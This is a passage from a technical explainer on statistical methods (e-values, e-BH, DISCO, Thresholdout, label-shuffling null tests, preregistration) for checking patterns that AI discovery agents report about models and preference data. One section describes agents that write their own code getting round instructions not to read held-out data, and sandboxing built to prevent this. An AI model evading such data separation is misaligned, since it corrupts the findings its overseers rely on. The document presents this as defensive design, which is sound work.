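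$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}$$

The analyst has to choose $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$ the formula is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 50 and a p-value of 0.05 becomes 2.2. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which counts against the finding.

The conversion can lose a lot of evidence. The one-sided p-value for 61 wins in 100 is 0.018, which converts to 3.8, a third of what the direct bet earned. But the direct bet did well partly because its multipliers suited a win rate of about 60%.

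An agent can multiply e-values from successive batches of fresh data. For example, two batches that each have a p-value of 0.01, converted to an e-value of 5, have a combined e-value of 25. The agent can look at the first result before deciding whether to collect the second batch, because under the null hypothesis the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the first result was.

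### The e-BH rule

The e-BH rule adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. For $K$ hypotheses and a target FDR of $\alpha$, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

where $E_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. It then reports the top $k$ hypotheses. The table shows what this requires for 20 hypotheses and a target of 0.1.

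| Findings reported | E-value each needs | Equivalent p-value, with κ = 0.5 | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.000006 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.000025 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.050 |

A single finding with a p-value of 0.0001 fails because its e-value is 50 and the threshold for a single finding is 200, but if four findings each have that p-value, all four pass.

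With a single batch of data, this works less well than Benjamini-Yekutieli, which also allows any dependence between tests and under which a lone finding with a p-value of 0.0014 would pass. A smaller $\kappa$ gives strong results larger e-values. Setting it to 0.1 turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of about 400, but it also turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0.19 instead of 0.71, so a weak batch reduces the accumulated evidence more. The main reason to use e-values is that an agent can keep adding evidence to them.

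The proof of the guarantee is short. If e-BH reports $k$ hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha k)$. Each false finding makes up $1/k$ of the list, which is therefore at most $\alpha E/K$. Adding this up over the null hypotheses gives

$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{\text{nulls}} \mathbb{E}[E] \le \alpha$$

since there are at most $K$ nulls and each has an expected e-value of at most 1. Nothing in the argument requires the tests to be independent.

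The correction requires the number of hypotheses, $K$, to be fixed in advance, and an agent can easily break this condition. Suppose an agent tests true null hypotheses one at a time with all-or-nothing bets. The $k$-th is a fair bet that pays $10k$ with probability $1/(10k)$ and nothing otherwise. The agent stops at the first payout and corrects only for the $k$ hypotheses it has tested, so that payout always meets the threshold of $10k$. Within 20 hypotheses, the chance of a false finding is 31% instead of 10%. Correcting for 20 from the start would prevent this, but it loses power if the agent tests only five.

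### How DISCO works

DISCO, which Madras and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, is designed to correct only for the hypotheses actually tested. It searches for patterns in the behaviour of a target model, such as the dishes for which the model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The agent has a limited number of queries and spends them in rounds:

1. A selector picks an existing hypothesis or proposes a new one.
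2. A separate call to a language model writes fresh queries, and the target model answers them.
3. The program runs a statistical test that the agent chose before the hypothesis's first queries.
4. It converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.
5. It freezes the hypothesis if the total has reached 50 or if this was the third round.

In the experiments, the program also abandoned any hypothesis whose total fell below 0.99. When the queries run out, it applies e-BH with $K$ equal to the number of hypotheses tested. With 900 queries in batches of 30, the agent could test up to 30 hypotheses. If it tests only ten, a lone finding needs an e-value of 100 instead of 300.

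To make this valid, DISCO restricts what the selector can read. The selector receives the wording of past hypotheses, the number of rounds spent on each, and a label rating the evidence as weak, moderate or strong, but not the exact e-values or the target model's answers. Given the labels, the exact e-value of a null hypothesis is therefore independent of how many other hypotheses the agent tested. This restores the proof step that fails when $K$ varies.

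The labels themselves still carry some information, and the guarantee includes a price for it:

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha\, E_A + \bar K\, P_H$$

Here $P_H$ is the probability that a null hypothesis reaches the upper limit, and $\bar K$ is the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test. $E_A$ is the average e-value of null hypotheses that haven't reached the limit, taken at whichever permitted number of rounds makes it highest. With a nominal target of 5%, up to 30 hypotheses, three rounds each, a limit of 200 and $\kappa = 0.5$, the bound is 5.2%. With a limit of 50 and $\kappa = 0.2$, it is 12%, although a tighter calculation lowers this to 6.8%. The experiments used a different guarantee, calculated after each run, which Madras and colleagues expect to hold about 97% of the time.

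### Five searches without an answer key

Madras and colleagues ran two text tasks and three image tasks. The text tasks were to find dishes whose recipes are longer in French, and topics on which a model avoids hedging words. The image tasks were to find prompts that change the coat colour of cats, prompts that produce right-handed people, and patterns that a model can or can't mirror accurately.

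The researchers first tried five methods without statistical correction. One asked the target model about its behaviour. Others spread queries over fixed categories or chose new queries after reading earlier answers. The most adaptive method, the investigator agent, kept a log of every answer and used it to plan further queries and write its conclusions.

Nobody has a list of the true patterns, so the researchers had to estimate the false discovery rate (FDR). They tested each reported pattern on 100 fresh queries. False findings should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should be above 0.5, while real patterns rarely give p-values that high. Doubling the share of p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share of findings that are false. If three findings out of ten have a p-value above 0.5, the estimated FDR is 60%. The estimate is too high when a reported pattern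 is the opposite of the truth, because the p-values for such patterns cluster near 1.

By this measure, the uncorrected methods had average false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. One model reported trouble mirroring dense patterns such as mazes and snowflakes, but it succeeded in 99 of 100 fresh trials.

The table compares the investigator agent with the corrected methods. A finding counts as verified if its p-value on the fresh queries is 0.05 or less. The target FDR was 0.1.

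| Method | Estimated FDR, text | Estimated FDR, images | Verified findings per run, text | Verified findings per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, uncorrected | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent, then e-BH | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Adaptive rounds, e-BH with fixed K | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive rounds, report any e-value above 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

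Adding e-BH to the five uncorrected methods reduced verified findings by 36% on average for the same number of queries. The stricter standard explains only part of this loss, because the corrected versions also had to reserve half of their queries for testing, which left only half for searching.

DISCO made considerably more discoveries than the other methods with an FDR guarantee. Its estimated FDR was far below the permitted 0.1, which suggests that it could have reported more. The simple rule in the last row did about as well, but it has no theoretical guarantee of controlling the FDR. It exceeded the target FDR in simulations where real patterns were sparse, so its success here probably depended on the agents proposing many true hypotheses.

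DISCO's figures average two versions. One used the coarse labels, and the other showed the selector exact e-values and the target's answers, which changed the guarantee. On the text tasks, the version with coarse labels had 8.9 verified findings per run and the other had 5.3. On the image tasks, they were nearly equal. Withholding information from the selector therefore doesn't seem to have harmed the search.

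### What the guarantee leaves out

DISCO's guarantee assumes that the program has the exact distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis. Counts of successes can produce only certain p-values, so the program has to randomise the p-values slightly to make them uniform under the null. The guarantee also assumes that the target's answers don't depend on earlier queries, which is reasonable for a model that doesn't change or retain information from earlier queries.

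If the agent revises a hypothesis, even just its wording, it must treat the result as a new hypothesis, with evidence that starts again from 1 and comes from new queries. Madras and colleagues leave reusing data and modifying hypotheses to future work, although both are central to how systems like ExperiGen work.

A pattern can also pass every test but hold only for the kind of prompt the agent writes. The agent that discovered a pattern also wrote the 100 verification queries, and automated raters judged the answers. If the agent always tests "gentle cats" with prompts set in autumn gardens, the new queries may repeat the same confounding. Vague hypotheses are also a problem, because the agent may interpret them differently the second time. The researchers suspect this is why some methods exceeded the target FDR even after e-BH. For example, when a model described its own tendencies in drawing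 right-handed people, the estimated FDR after correction was 0.29.

Researchers can apply the same statistics to features inside a model. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026) compares a model's behaviour with and without each SAE feature. Each comparison updates the feature's running e-value, so the researcher can stop at any point. The test used GPT-2 small to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. Of 89 candidate features, six passed at an FDR of 5%, and five of those had published interpretations that fitted the task. For six of 89 features to pass at that FDR under the basic e-BH rule, each needs an e-value of at least about 297.

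Knockoffs found nothing on the same data, but this may be weaker evidence against the other method's findings than it seems. If Khera used the knockoff+ rule with the same 5% target, it could only have reported either no features or at least 20. The two methods also test different things, since removing a feature tests whether the model needs it, while knockoffs test for an association.

### A held-out set wears out

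All of these methods need a model that can answer new queries, such as a reward model. A developer can write new pairs of responses, score them with the reward model and use DISCO to test whether the model favours emojis. Testing whether *annotators* favour emojis requires new labels, but a preference dataset contains a fixed number. If 5% of 10,000 held-out pairs contain an emoji in only one response, the agent has 500 relevant pairs, or five batches of 100.

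The e-BH rule doesn't solve this problem, even though it allows any dependence between e-values. Each e-value must still average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and this fails if the agent wrote the hypothesis after seeing how those same pairs turned out.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a held-out set that an analyst can consult repeatedly. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Suppose each pair scores 1 if the annotator's choice agrees with the agent's hypothesis, 0 if it disagrees, and 0.5 if the hypothesis doesn't apply. The agent can study the exploration pairs freely. When it submits a hypothesis, Thresholdout compares the average score on the exploration pairs with the average on the held-out pairs:

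- If the two are close, say within 0.02 plus some random noise, it returns the exploration average. The agent learns only that the hypothesis held up.
- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and reduces an "overfitting budget" by one. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that changing one held-out pair would hardly change the probability of any answer. The agent therefore can't fit its next hypothesis to the quirks of particular pairs.

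With Thresholdout, the number of hypotheses tested can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit. But the constants in the proof are very large. Measuring 100 hypotheses to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, allowing for ten overfits, is guaranteed only with about 14 million held-out pairs. Giving each hypothesis its own pairs would take about 41,000 in total under a standard bound. Thresholdout needs less data only when the number of hypotheses is enormous. For a million hypotheses, it needs about 28 million pairs, compared with about 875 million if each hypothesis has its own. These are worst-case figures, and Thresholdout may work well with far less data, but the proof would not then guarantee the results.

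In preference data, overfitting is also harder to detect when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature applies to 5% of pairs, and its win rate is 80% in the exploration data but 50% in the held-out data. Averaged over all pairs, the scores differ by only 0.015, so a threshold of 0.02 would usually miss the overfitting. The guarantee also assumes that pairs are independent, which they aren't when they share annotators or prompts.

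### Answering only yes or no

Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler approach, based on counting the possible tests. If an agent receives only "yes" or "no" after each test, there are at most two possible second hypotheses, four possible third hypotheses, and so on. An agent that runs ten tests therefore chooses them from at most 1,023 possible ones. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,023 is valid however the agent chooses, and gives a threshold of about 0.00005.

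If the agent receives only yes-or-no answers, ten tests chosen in sequence need only about 1.8 times as many pairs as ten tests fixed in advance to detect the same effect with 80% power. Giving each test its own pairs would take ten times as many as the fixed tests. The agent must receive nothing else from the held-out data, including p-values and example pairs. The method in *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also returns only yes-or-no answers, and it covers a wider range of hypotheses than Thresholdout.

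The count grows more slowly when most answers are "no". Sun and colleagues' REUSE method uses this by dividing its error allowance according to the number of rounds and earlier successes. Each success reveals something about the evaluation data, so later tests get a smaller allowance. With one candidate per round and a total allowance of 0.05, the 20th test gets about 0.00006 if no earlier candidate has passed, but only 0.000000006 if three have.

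Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with an agent that tried to improve a classifier over 200 rounds, using the same 2,000 evaluation examples in every round. When the program kept the best-scoring change, 75 of about 390 accepted changes in 30 runs were not real improvements. REUSE accepted none of these false improvements, and neither did a plain Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible comparisons, even though Bonferroni lacks a guarantee against adaptive dependence. REUSE had more statistical power, improving the classifier by 7.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for Bonferroni.

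An agent can learn more from the labels if the developer reveals them in batches. He et al. propose a rule called Lock Before Reveal, which fixes the analysis of each batch before the agent sees its outcomes. In their experiments with no real effect, the rule lowered false positives from 11.1% to 6.8%, about the same rate as without a search. For preference data, a developer could split 10,000 held-out pairs into ten batches. The agent could use the first four batches to generate as many hypotheses as it likes, but a hypothesis written after the fourth would collect e-values only from the remaining six. At the end, the developer would use e-BH to correct for a maximum number of hypotheses set at the start. Hypotheses written late would have little data left to test them. The developer should also keep each annotator's pairs in one batch.

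### Enforcing the separation in software

These rules work only if the agent can't get around them. An instruction not to open the held-out file is weak protection when the agent writes and runs its own code. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) proposes building the rules into the software instead.

The main program allows hypothesis tests only through a function that also updates an error budget using LORD, a method for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) when hypotheses arrive one at a time. Each test uses part of the budget, and each discovery restores some of it. In Sargsyan's example, the first test passes at a threshold of 0.00027, which raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The second test has a p-value of 0.048, so it fails, although it would have passed at 0.05. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses and a target FDR of 5%,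 this approach had an FDR of about 1%, compared with 41% for a fixed threshold of 0.05.

A correct budget doesn't help if the p-values are biased, so the program also controls access to the data. It passes only the exploration data to the agent's code, then runs the statistical test itself on held-out data. Each hypothesis gets a separate part of the held-out data. This suits LORD, whose FDR guarantee requires independent p-values, but it uses up a preference dataset quickly. With 10,000 held-out pairs, 20 hypotheses get 500 each.

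For stronger protection, Sargsyan built a sandbox in which the held-out file doesn't exist while the agent's code runs. The code couldn't read the file even when it had the exact path. But the main program doesn't use the sandbox yet, so the case studies relied on the weaker method of passing the agent's code only the exploration data.

A sandbox also can't hide data that the agent can get elsewhere. The wine dataset in one of the examples comes with a popular Python library, and the language model behind the agent may have been trained on public preference datasets such as HH-RLHF. Newly collected labels that the developer has never published are much safer for the final test.

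## Running the tool where there is nothing to find

A developer can check a discovery tool without collecting new labels by running it on data that can't contain the pattern it looks for. Any pattern it reports there is a false positive. The best-known example of such a test is an fMRI study of a dead salmon.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 small volumes (voxels), using a significance threshold of 0.001 and no correction for multiple testing. Sixteen voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

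Chance alone would produce about eight significant voxels on average. Standard processing also blurs neighbouring voxels together, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like real activity. After correction for either the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxel was significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 26% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* had not used such a correction. They also warned that correction doesn't remove the winner's curse.

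### A language model with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, one of the models in the UNMASK experiments, after replacing its learned weights with random numbers. The resulting network has learned nothing about language. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged its internal values over each sentence, and looked for signs of whether the review was positive.

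The paper first correlates the sentiment labels with the main directions of variation in each layer. Some correlations are significant at the 0.05 level. The paper calls this the easy case because they are no longer significant after a correction for multiple testing.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the network's internal values. It did better than guessing on sentences left out of its training. A correction is less likely to remove this result, because the probe may have found something real that was already in the sentences. A random network still gives the same word similar internal values each time, so a probe can learn that sentences with "awful" tend to be negative.

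A larger experiment used 1,000 sentences and compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, this means for each layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. BERT may still represent sentiment in its later layers, where its advantage was growing, but the fact that its probes beat guessing is poor evidence of this.

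Some findings did hold up when compared with random networks. BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks at identifying parts of speech. In another test, probes used the small language model Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The model's word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

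### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, one with all its weights redrawn at random, and one that kept only its learned word embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so the same word produced a different input each time.

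For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

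The examples suggest why random networks score well. One random network had a feature that was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another had a feature for "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, which Llama described as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the usual score doesn't capture when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Features of random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those of trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers.

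Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point and trained the rest normally. Descriptions of this restricted SAE's features predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE of the type that WIMHF uses. On editing facts inside the model, the restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

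This baseline is less random than it sounds. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. They describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs themselves.

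### What random networks imply for preference data

Neither study shows that WIMHF's patterns are false. Both test whether an SAE reveals what a network has learned, whereas WIMHF uses a network only to represent the responses. If a feature activates on the word "sustainability" and annotators prefer the alternatives to responses containing it, the association is real even if a random network would have produced the same feature. The evidence about annotators comes from their labels, which the network did not help produce.

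The results do weaken the argument that a description can be trusted because its fidelity score is high. A high score shows that a model can predict where a feature is active, but this may be possible just because the feature follows a single word. The description can still refer to a much grander idea, as the "Stark" example shows. An analyst can check for this by looking at which words account for most of the feature's activity.

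A random network is also a useful baseline for a tool like WIMHF. The analyst could replace the embedding model with a randomised one, rerun everything, and compare how well the two sets of features predict the annotators' choices. If they do equally well, the trained embedding adds nothing to the prediction, and counting words might have been enough.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that are easy to confuse. The table applies them to preference data.

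| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Would shuffled labels reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary settings | Emojis have the largest effect in one half of the pairs and none in the other | Often |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | On HH-RLHF, 32 features of the responses achieve 30% of a reward model's gain over guessing | No |
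| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Emojis and exclamation marks always occur together | No |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The analysis measures one thing and the report claims another | Emoji responses win more often, so the report says that annotators like emojis | No |

According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest of these because more data doesn't solve it. The paper's simplest example is a network that copies its input to two internal nodes and switches on its output if either node is on. An explanation that mentions only the first node and one that mentions only the second both predict the output perfectly. They are also equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. Forcing one node on at a time shows that both matter.

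Very different lists of principles can likewise predict the same preferences about equally well. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides a milder example. It analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using features that included explicit and implicit agreement with the user. The estimated effects of these two features had a negative correlation stronger than 0.3, so a higher estimate for one tended to come with a lower estimate for the other. According to the paper, the individual effects may be unreliable. In such cases, the analyst should report that people may prefer either kind of agreement, or both, until tests with edited responses can separate them.

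### Shuffling the labels

In the basic null run for preference data, the analyst keeps every prompt and response but shuffles the labels, which breaks any connection between the texts and the choices. The analyst then reruns every step that uses the labels. For WIMHF, this means only refitting the regressions. For Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model has to read the shuffled pairs and write new principles for each shuffle.

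Suppose such a tool writes 100 principles, each of which applies to 40 pairs, and the best one matches 30 of the 40 choices. For a principle chosen in advance, the one-sided p-value would be 0.001. The analyst shuffles the labels 99 times, reruns everything, and records how many choices the best principle matches in each run. In 10 of the 99 runs it matches at least 30. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1} = \frac{10+1}{99+1} = 0.11$$

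where $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that did at least as well as the real data. If the labels have nothing to do with the texts, the real dataset is just one of 100 equivalent datasets, so the chance that it ranks in the top 11 is 11%. Comparing the best result from each run also accounts for the number of principles the tool tried.

Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. Many programs calculate $b/m$ instead, which is zero if no shuffle beats the real data. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

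The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Nineteen shuffles are enough to reach 0.05, so the method is practical even when each run requires many calls to a language model. Testing WIMHF's 22 LMArena features separately, with a Bonferroni correction, would take at least 439 shuffles.

Keeping the original principles and shuffling the labels only for the final test would take less computation, but it would leave out the step where a language model fits principles to the labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) illustrates the danger in a study of language models' internal directions. An effect in Llama-3.2-3B passed a comparison with random directions, but directions found by applying the study's own method to shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

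Some pipelines pass this test easily. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to choose between three labels. Accuracy was 69–91% with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, which is about chance. This makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the high accuracy. It doesn't show that the models had computed the answer, because probes that relied on information already in the input would also fall to chance when the labels were shuffled.

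### What the shuffle has to preserve

A completely random shuffle also destroys patterns that the analyst already knows about, such as a preference for longer responses. Any feature that is more common in longer responses will then look surprising.

Suppose emoji responses won 61 of 100 pairs. The emoji response was the longer one in 80 of the 100 pairs, and longer responses win 65% of the time across a large dataset. Length alone would therefore give the emoji responses 80 × 0.65 + 20 × 0.35 = 59 wins. If coin flips decided the labels, the emoji responses would win 61 or more pairs only 1.8% of the time. To preserve the effect of length, the analyst can record whether the longer response won each pair and shuffle those records among pairs with similar length differences. The emoji responses then win 61 or more pairs in about 38% of shuffles.

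*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses both kinds of shuffle on labels that mark which of two words was chosen. One shuffle is completely random. The other keeps the overall set of chosen words and the difficulty of the items fixed, to rule out word frequency as an explanation.

When annotators' tastes vary, as with the 20 annotators in the earlier emoji example, shuffling single labels gives a false positive about 25% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. The analyst should instead choose annotators at random and reverse all of their labels. Someone who picked the emoji 70% of the time is then recorded as picking it 30% of the time, so each person remains as consistent as before. This works if tastes vary symmetrically around the average.

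Reversing all of someone's labels also reverses their preference for length, so the two methods conflict. In a regression, the analyst can first subtract the predicted effect of length and reverse only what is left. That isn't possible when a language model reads the labelled pairs. The analyst could instead shuffle labels within length groups to check the search, and use one average per annotator in the final test on held-out data.

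Pairs that share a prompt can also depend on each other. If an annotator picked one of four responses and the dataset records this as three pairs, shuffling the labels of each pair separately could produce a set with no overall winner. Choosing a new winner at random from the four avoids this.

An agent can design such a test itself, but someone should check what it holds constant. In an example from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an agent tested whether the region around a gene had unusually many links to immune traits. It compared the region with 500 random regions of the same length. Matching the length was sensible, but the listed steps don't include matching the number of genes, so the region might stand out simply because it contains a gene.

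### Swapping the responses and planting a pattern

Swapping Responses A and B, along with their labels, should leave every finding unchanged. Findings may change, however, if a language model favours the first response when it is uncertain. Suppose a dataset always lists the chosen response first, and friendliness has no effect on choices. A model correctly marks the friendlier response in 80% of pairs and marks the first response in the rest. The marked response will be the chosen one in half of the 80% and all of the remaining 20%, or 60% of pairs overall. Marking each pair in both orders and averaging the results gives the correct figure of 50%.

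People can have the same bias, and swapping the order afterwards can't undo it. Developers have to randomise the order when they collect the labels. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) randomised it for 100 annotators who compared AI-written answers with real users' answers.

Null runs measure only false positives, and a tool that never reports anything would pass them all. To measure how often a tool finds real patterns, the analyst can plant some. For example, they could add a proverb to the end of one response in 5% of the pairs and set the labels so that this response wins 65% of the time. If the tool finds 14 of 20 such patterns, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. Repeating this with rarer and weaker patterns would show what the tool is likely to miss. Planted patterns are probably cleaner than natural ones, so the measured detection rate may be too high.

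New labels can't affect which features a label-blind tool learns, so the analyst has to change the texts too. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of SAE, including the type WIMHF uses, recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all from the most common, while still accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. These rates don't carry over directly to WIMHF, because the test packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and WIMHF looks for 32 in 1,536. But the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well and still miss most of the rare patterns.

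### A low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting these artefacts "a low bar". Passing a label shuffle shows only that the choices are somehow related to the texts. The sustainability pattern in Community Alignment would almost certainly pass, although the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. An effect's size compared with the null runs is more informative than its p-value.

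The paper favours judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control a system. There is a good case for applying this standard to preference data. Movva and colleagues made a reward model much safer by relabelling refusals on LMArena, and that result doesn't depend on knowing why users voted against the refusals. It is also easier to test whether a description helps a developer fix a dataset than whether it is the single correct explanation of thousands of people's choices.

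But usefulness needs a baseline too. The paper warns that a benchmark of usefulness without a null or a measure of uncertainty "can still return dead salmons". For the relabelling experiment, flipping labels on pairs selected by several unrelated features would show how much the safety score varies. Usefulness also depends on the purpose. Relabelling the sustainability pairs might stop a reward model from penalising the topic where it is relevant, but it would also reward irrelevant advice.

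## A procedure for validating a discovered pattern

Each method so far catches only some kinds of error, so a developer who wants to rely on a pattern has to combine several. There doesn't seem to be an agreed standard for doing this with preference data. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration, which means publicly recording hypotheses and an analysis plan before running a study. According to Enkhbayar, multiple-testing corrections are standard in genomics and neuroscience but have received less attention in interpretability. The closest thing to a standard is probably the workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, in which researchers state the scope of a claim, report its uncertainty and compare it with null models. However, that workflow is for explaining neural networks, not annotators' choices.

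The procedure below is therefore a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. State which claim the evidence has to support: an association, an accurate description, a cause of annotators' choices, or an effect on a trained model.
2. Write down the pool of candidates and every choice in the analysis.
3. Split the data by annotator or prompt before running the discovery tool.
4. Freeze the descriptions and the method of marking pairs.
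5. Test on the held-out pairs at an error rate chosen in advance.
6. Report every effect with its interval, including the effects that failed the test.
7. Do a null run.
8. Repeat the test on another dataset.
9. Intervene, but only if the claim is about causes or training.

### Before anyone opens the held-out labels

In an invented dataset, 200 annotators have each labelled 100 pairs, and all 20,000 pairs have different prompts. The developer plans to run a tool that proposes 32 features and decides to claim only associations, such as "responses that offer further help win more often". Saying that annotators *like* offers of help would be a causal claim.

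The developer then lists the choices behind the analysis, such as which model marks the pairs, how its prompt is worded, and whether to adjust for length. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Mahale looked for the circuit (the set of internal connections) that GPT-2 small uses for the name-completion task in Khera's experiment. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings Mahale ran, all taken from published code, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about how the model works.

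Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Standardising the most influential setting reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Some of the disagreement was about the circuit's size, but 27.1% remained when Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size. A win rate is much simpler than a circuit, so analyses of preference data are probably more stable, but fixing only the most obvious choice may still leave many ways to run the analysis. The developer therefore names one main analysis and two alternatives, and commits to reporting all three.

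Next, the developer splits the data by annotator, with 100 in each half. Each prompt appears only once, so none can end up in both halves. The split offers less protection if someone has already studied the labels. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) stress in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that preregistration depends on the data not existing yet, whereas anyone can examine a public preference dataset before registering a plan for it. In this example the labels are private, and a colleague keeps the held-out half.

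The tool runs on the other half and proposes its 32 features, including "ends by offering further help". The developer now freezes the wording of all 32 and the instructions for marking pairs. Otherwise the developer could easily adjust the instructions until a result became significant. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, choosing among the available models and a few rephrased prompts was enough to produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

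Thomas and colleagues propose a stricter freeze, in which researchers register the prompt and a rule for choosing the model, then use the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written reviews among peer reviews from 2020, when there were presumably none. The other was to judge whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which was true about half the time. When a configuration produced the desired false result with one model, it failed to produce it with the next model in 73.9% of cases on the reviews and 72.7% on the diets. They then registered the experiment itself, and six of the seven configurations that had produced the false result with the previous model failed to do so with the first new one.

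The diet figure is less impressive than it looks because a configuration counted as successful if it favoured the second day in at least 53% of 100 comparisons, which coin flips would do 31% of the time. Many of the successes may have been flukes that almost any fresh test would expose. More importantly, a new model provides new marks but not new preference labels, so this kind of freeze can't replace held-out data.

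### How many pairs the test needs

The developer can check whether the test is worth running before seeing any held-out labels. The offer of help separates 10% of the pairs, meaning that one response makes such an offer and the other doesn't. That leaves 1,000 relevant pairs in the held-out half. With a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests, a feature needs a p-value below 0.0016, or a z-score of 3.16. If the true win rate is $w$, the number of relevant pairs needed for 80% power is

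$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}}}{2w - 1}\right)^2$$

where $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. For a win rate of 53%, this is $(4.00/0.06)^2$, or about 4,400 pairs. The requirement grows quickly as the effect shrinks.

| True win rate | Relevant pairs needed, 32 tests | Relevant pairs needed, one test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 200 |
| 55% | 1,600 | 800 |
| 53% | 4,400 | 2,200 |
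| 52% | 10,000 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 40,000 | 19,600 |

With 1,000 relevant pairs, the test can reliably detect only win rates of about 56% or more. The developer runs it anyway, because some of the other 31 features may have larger effects.

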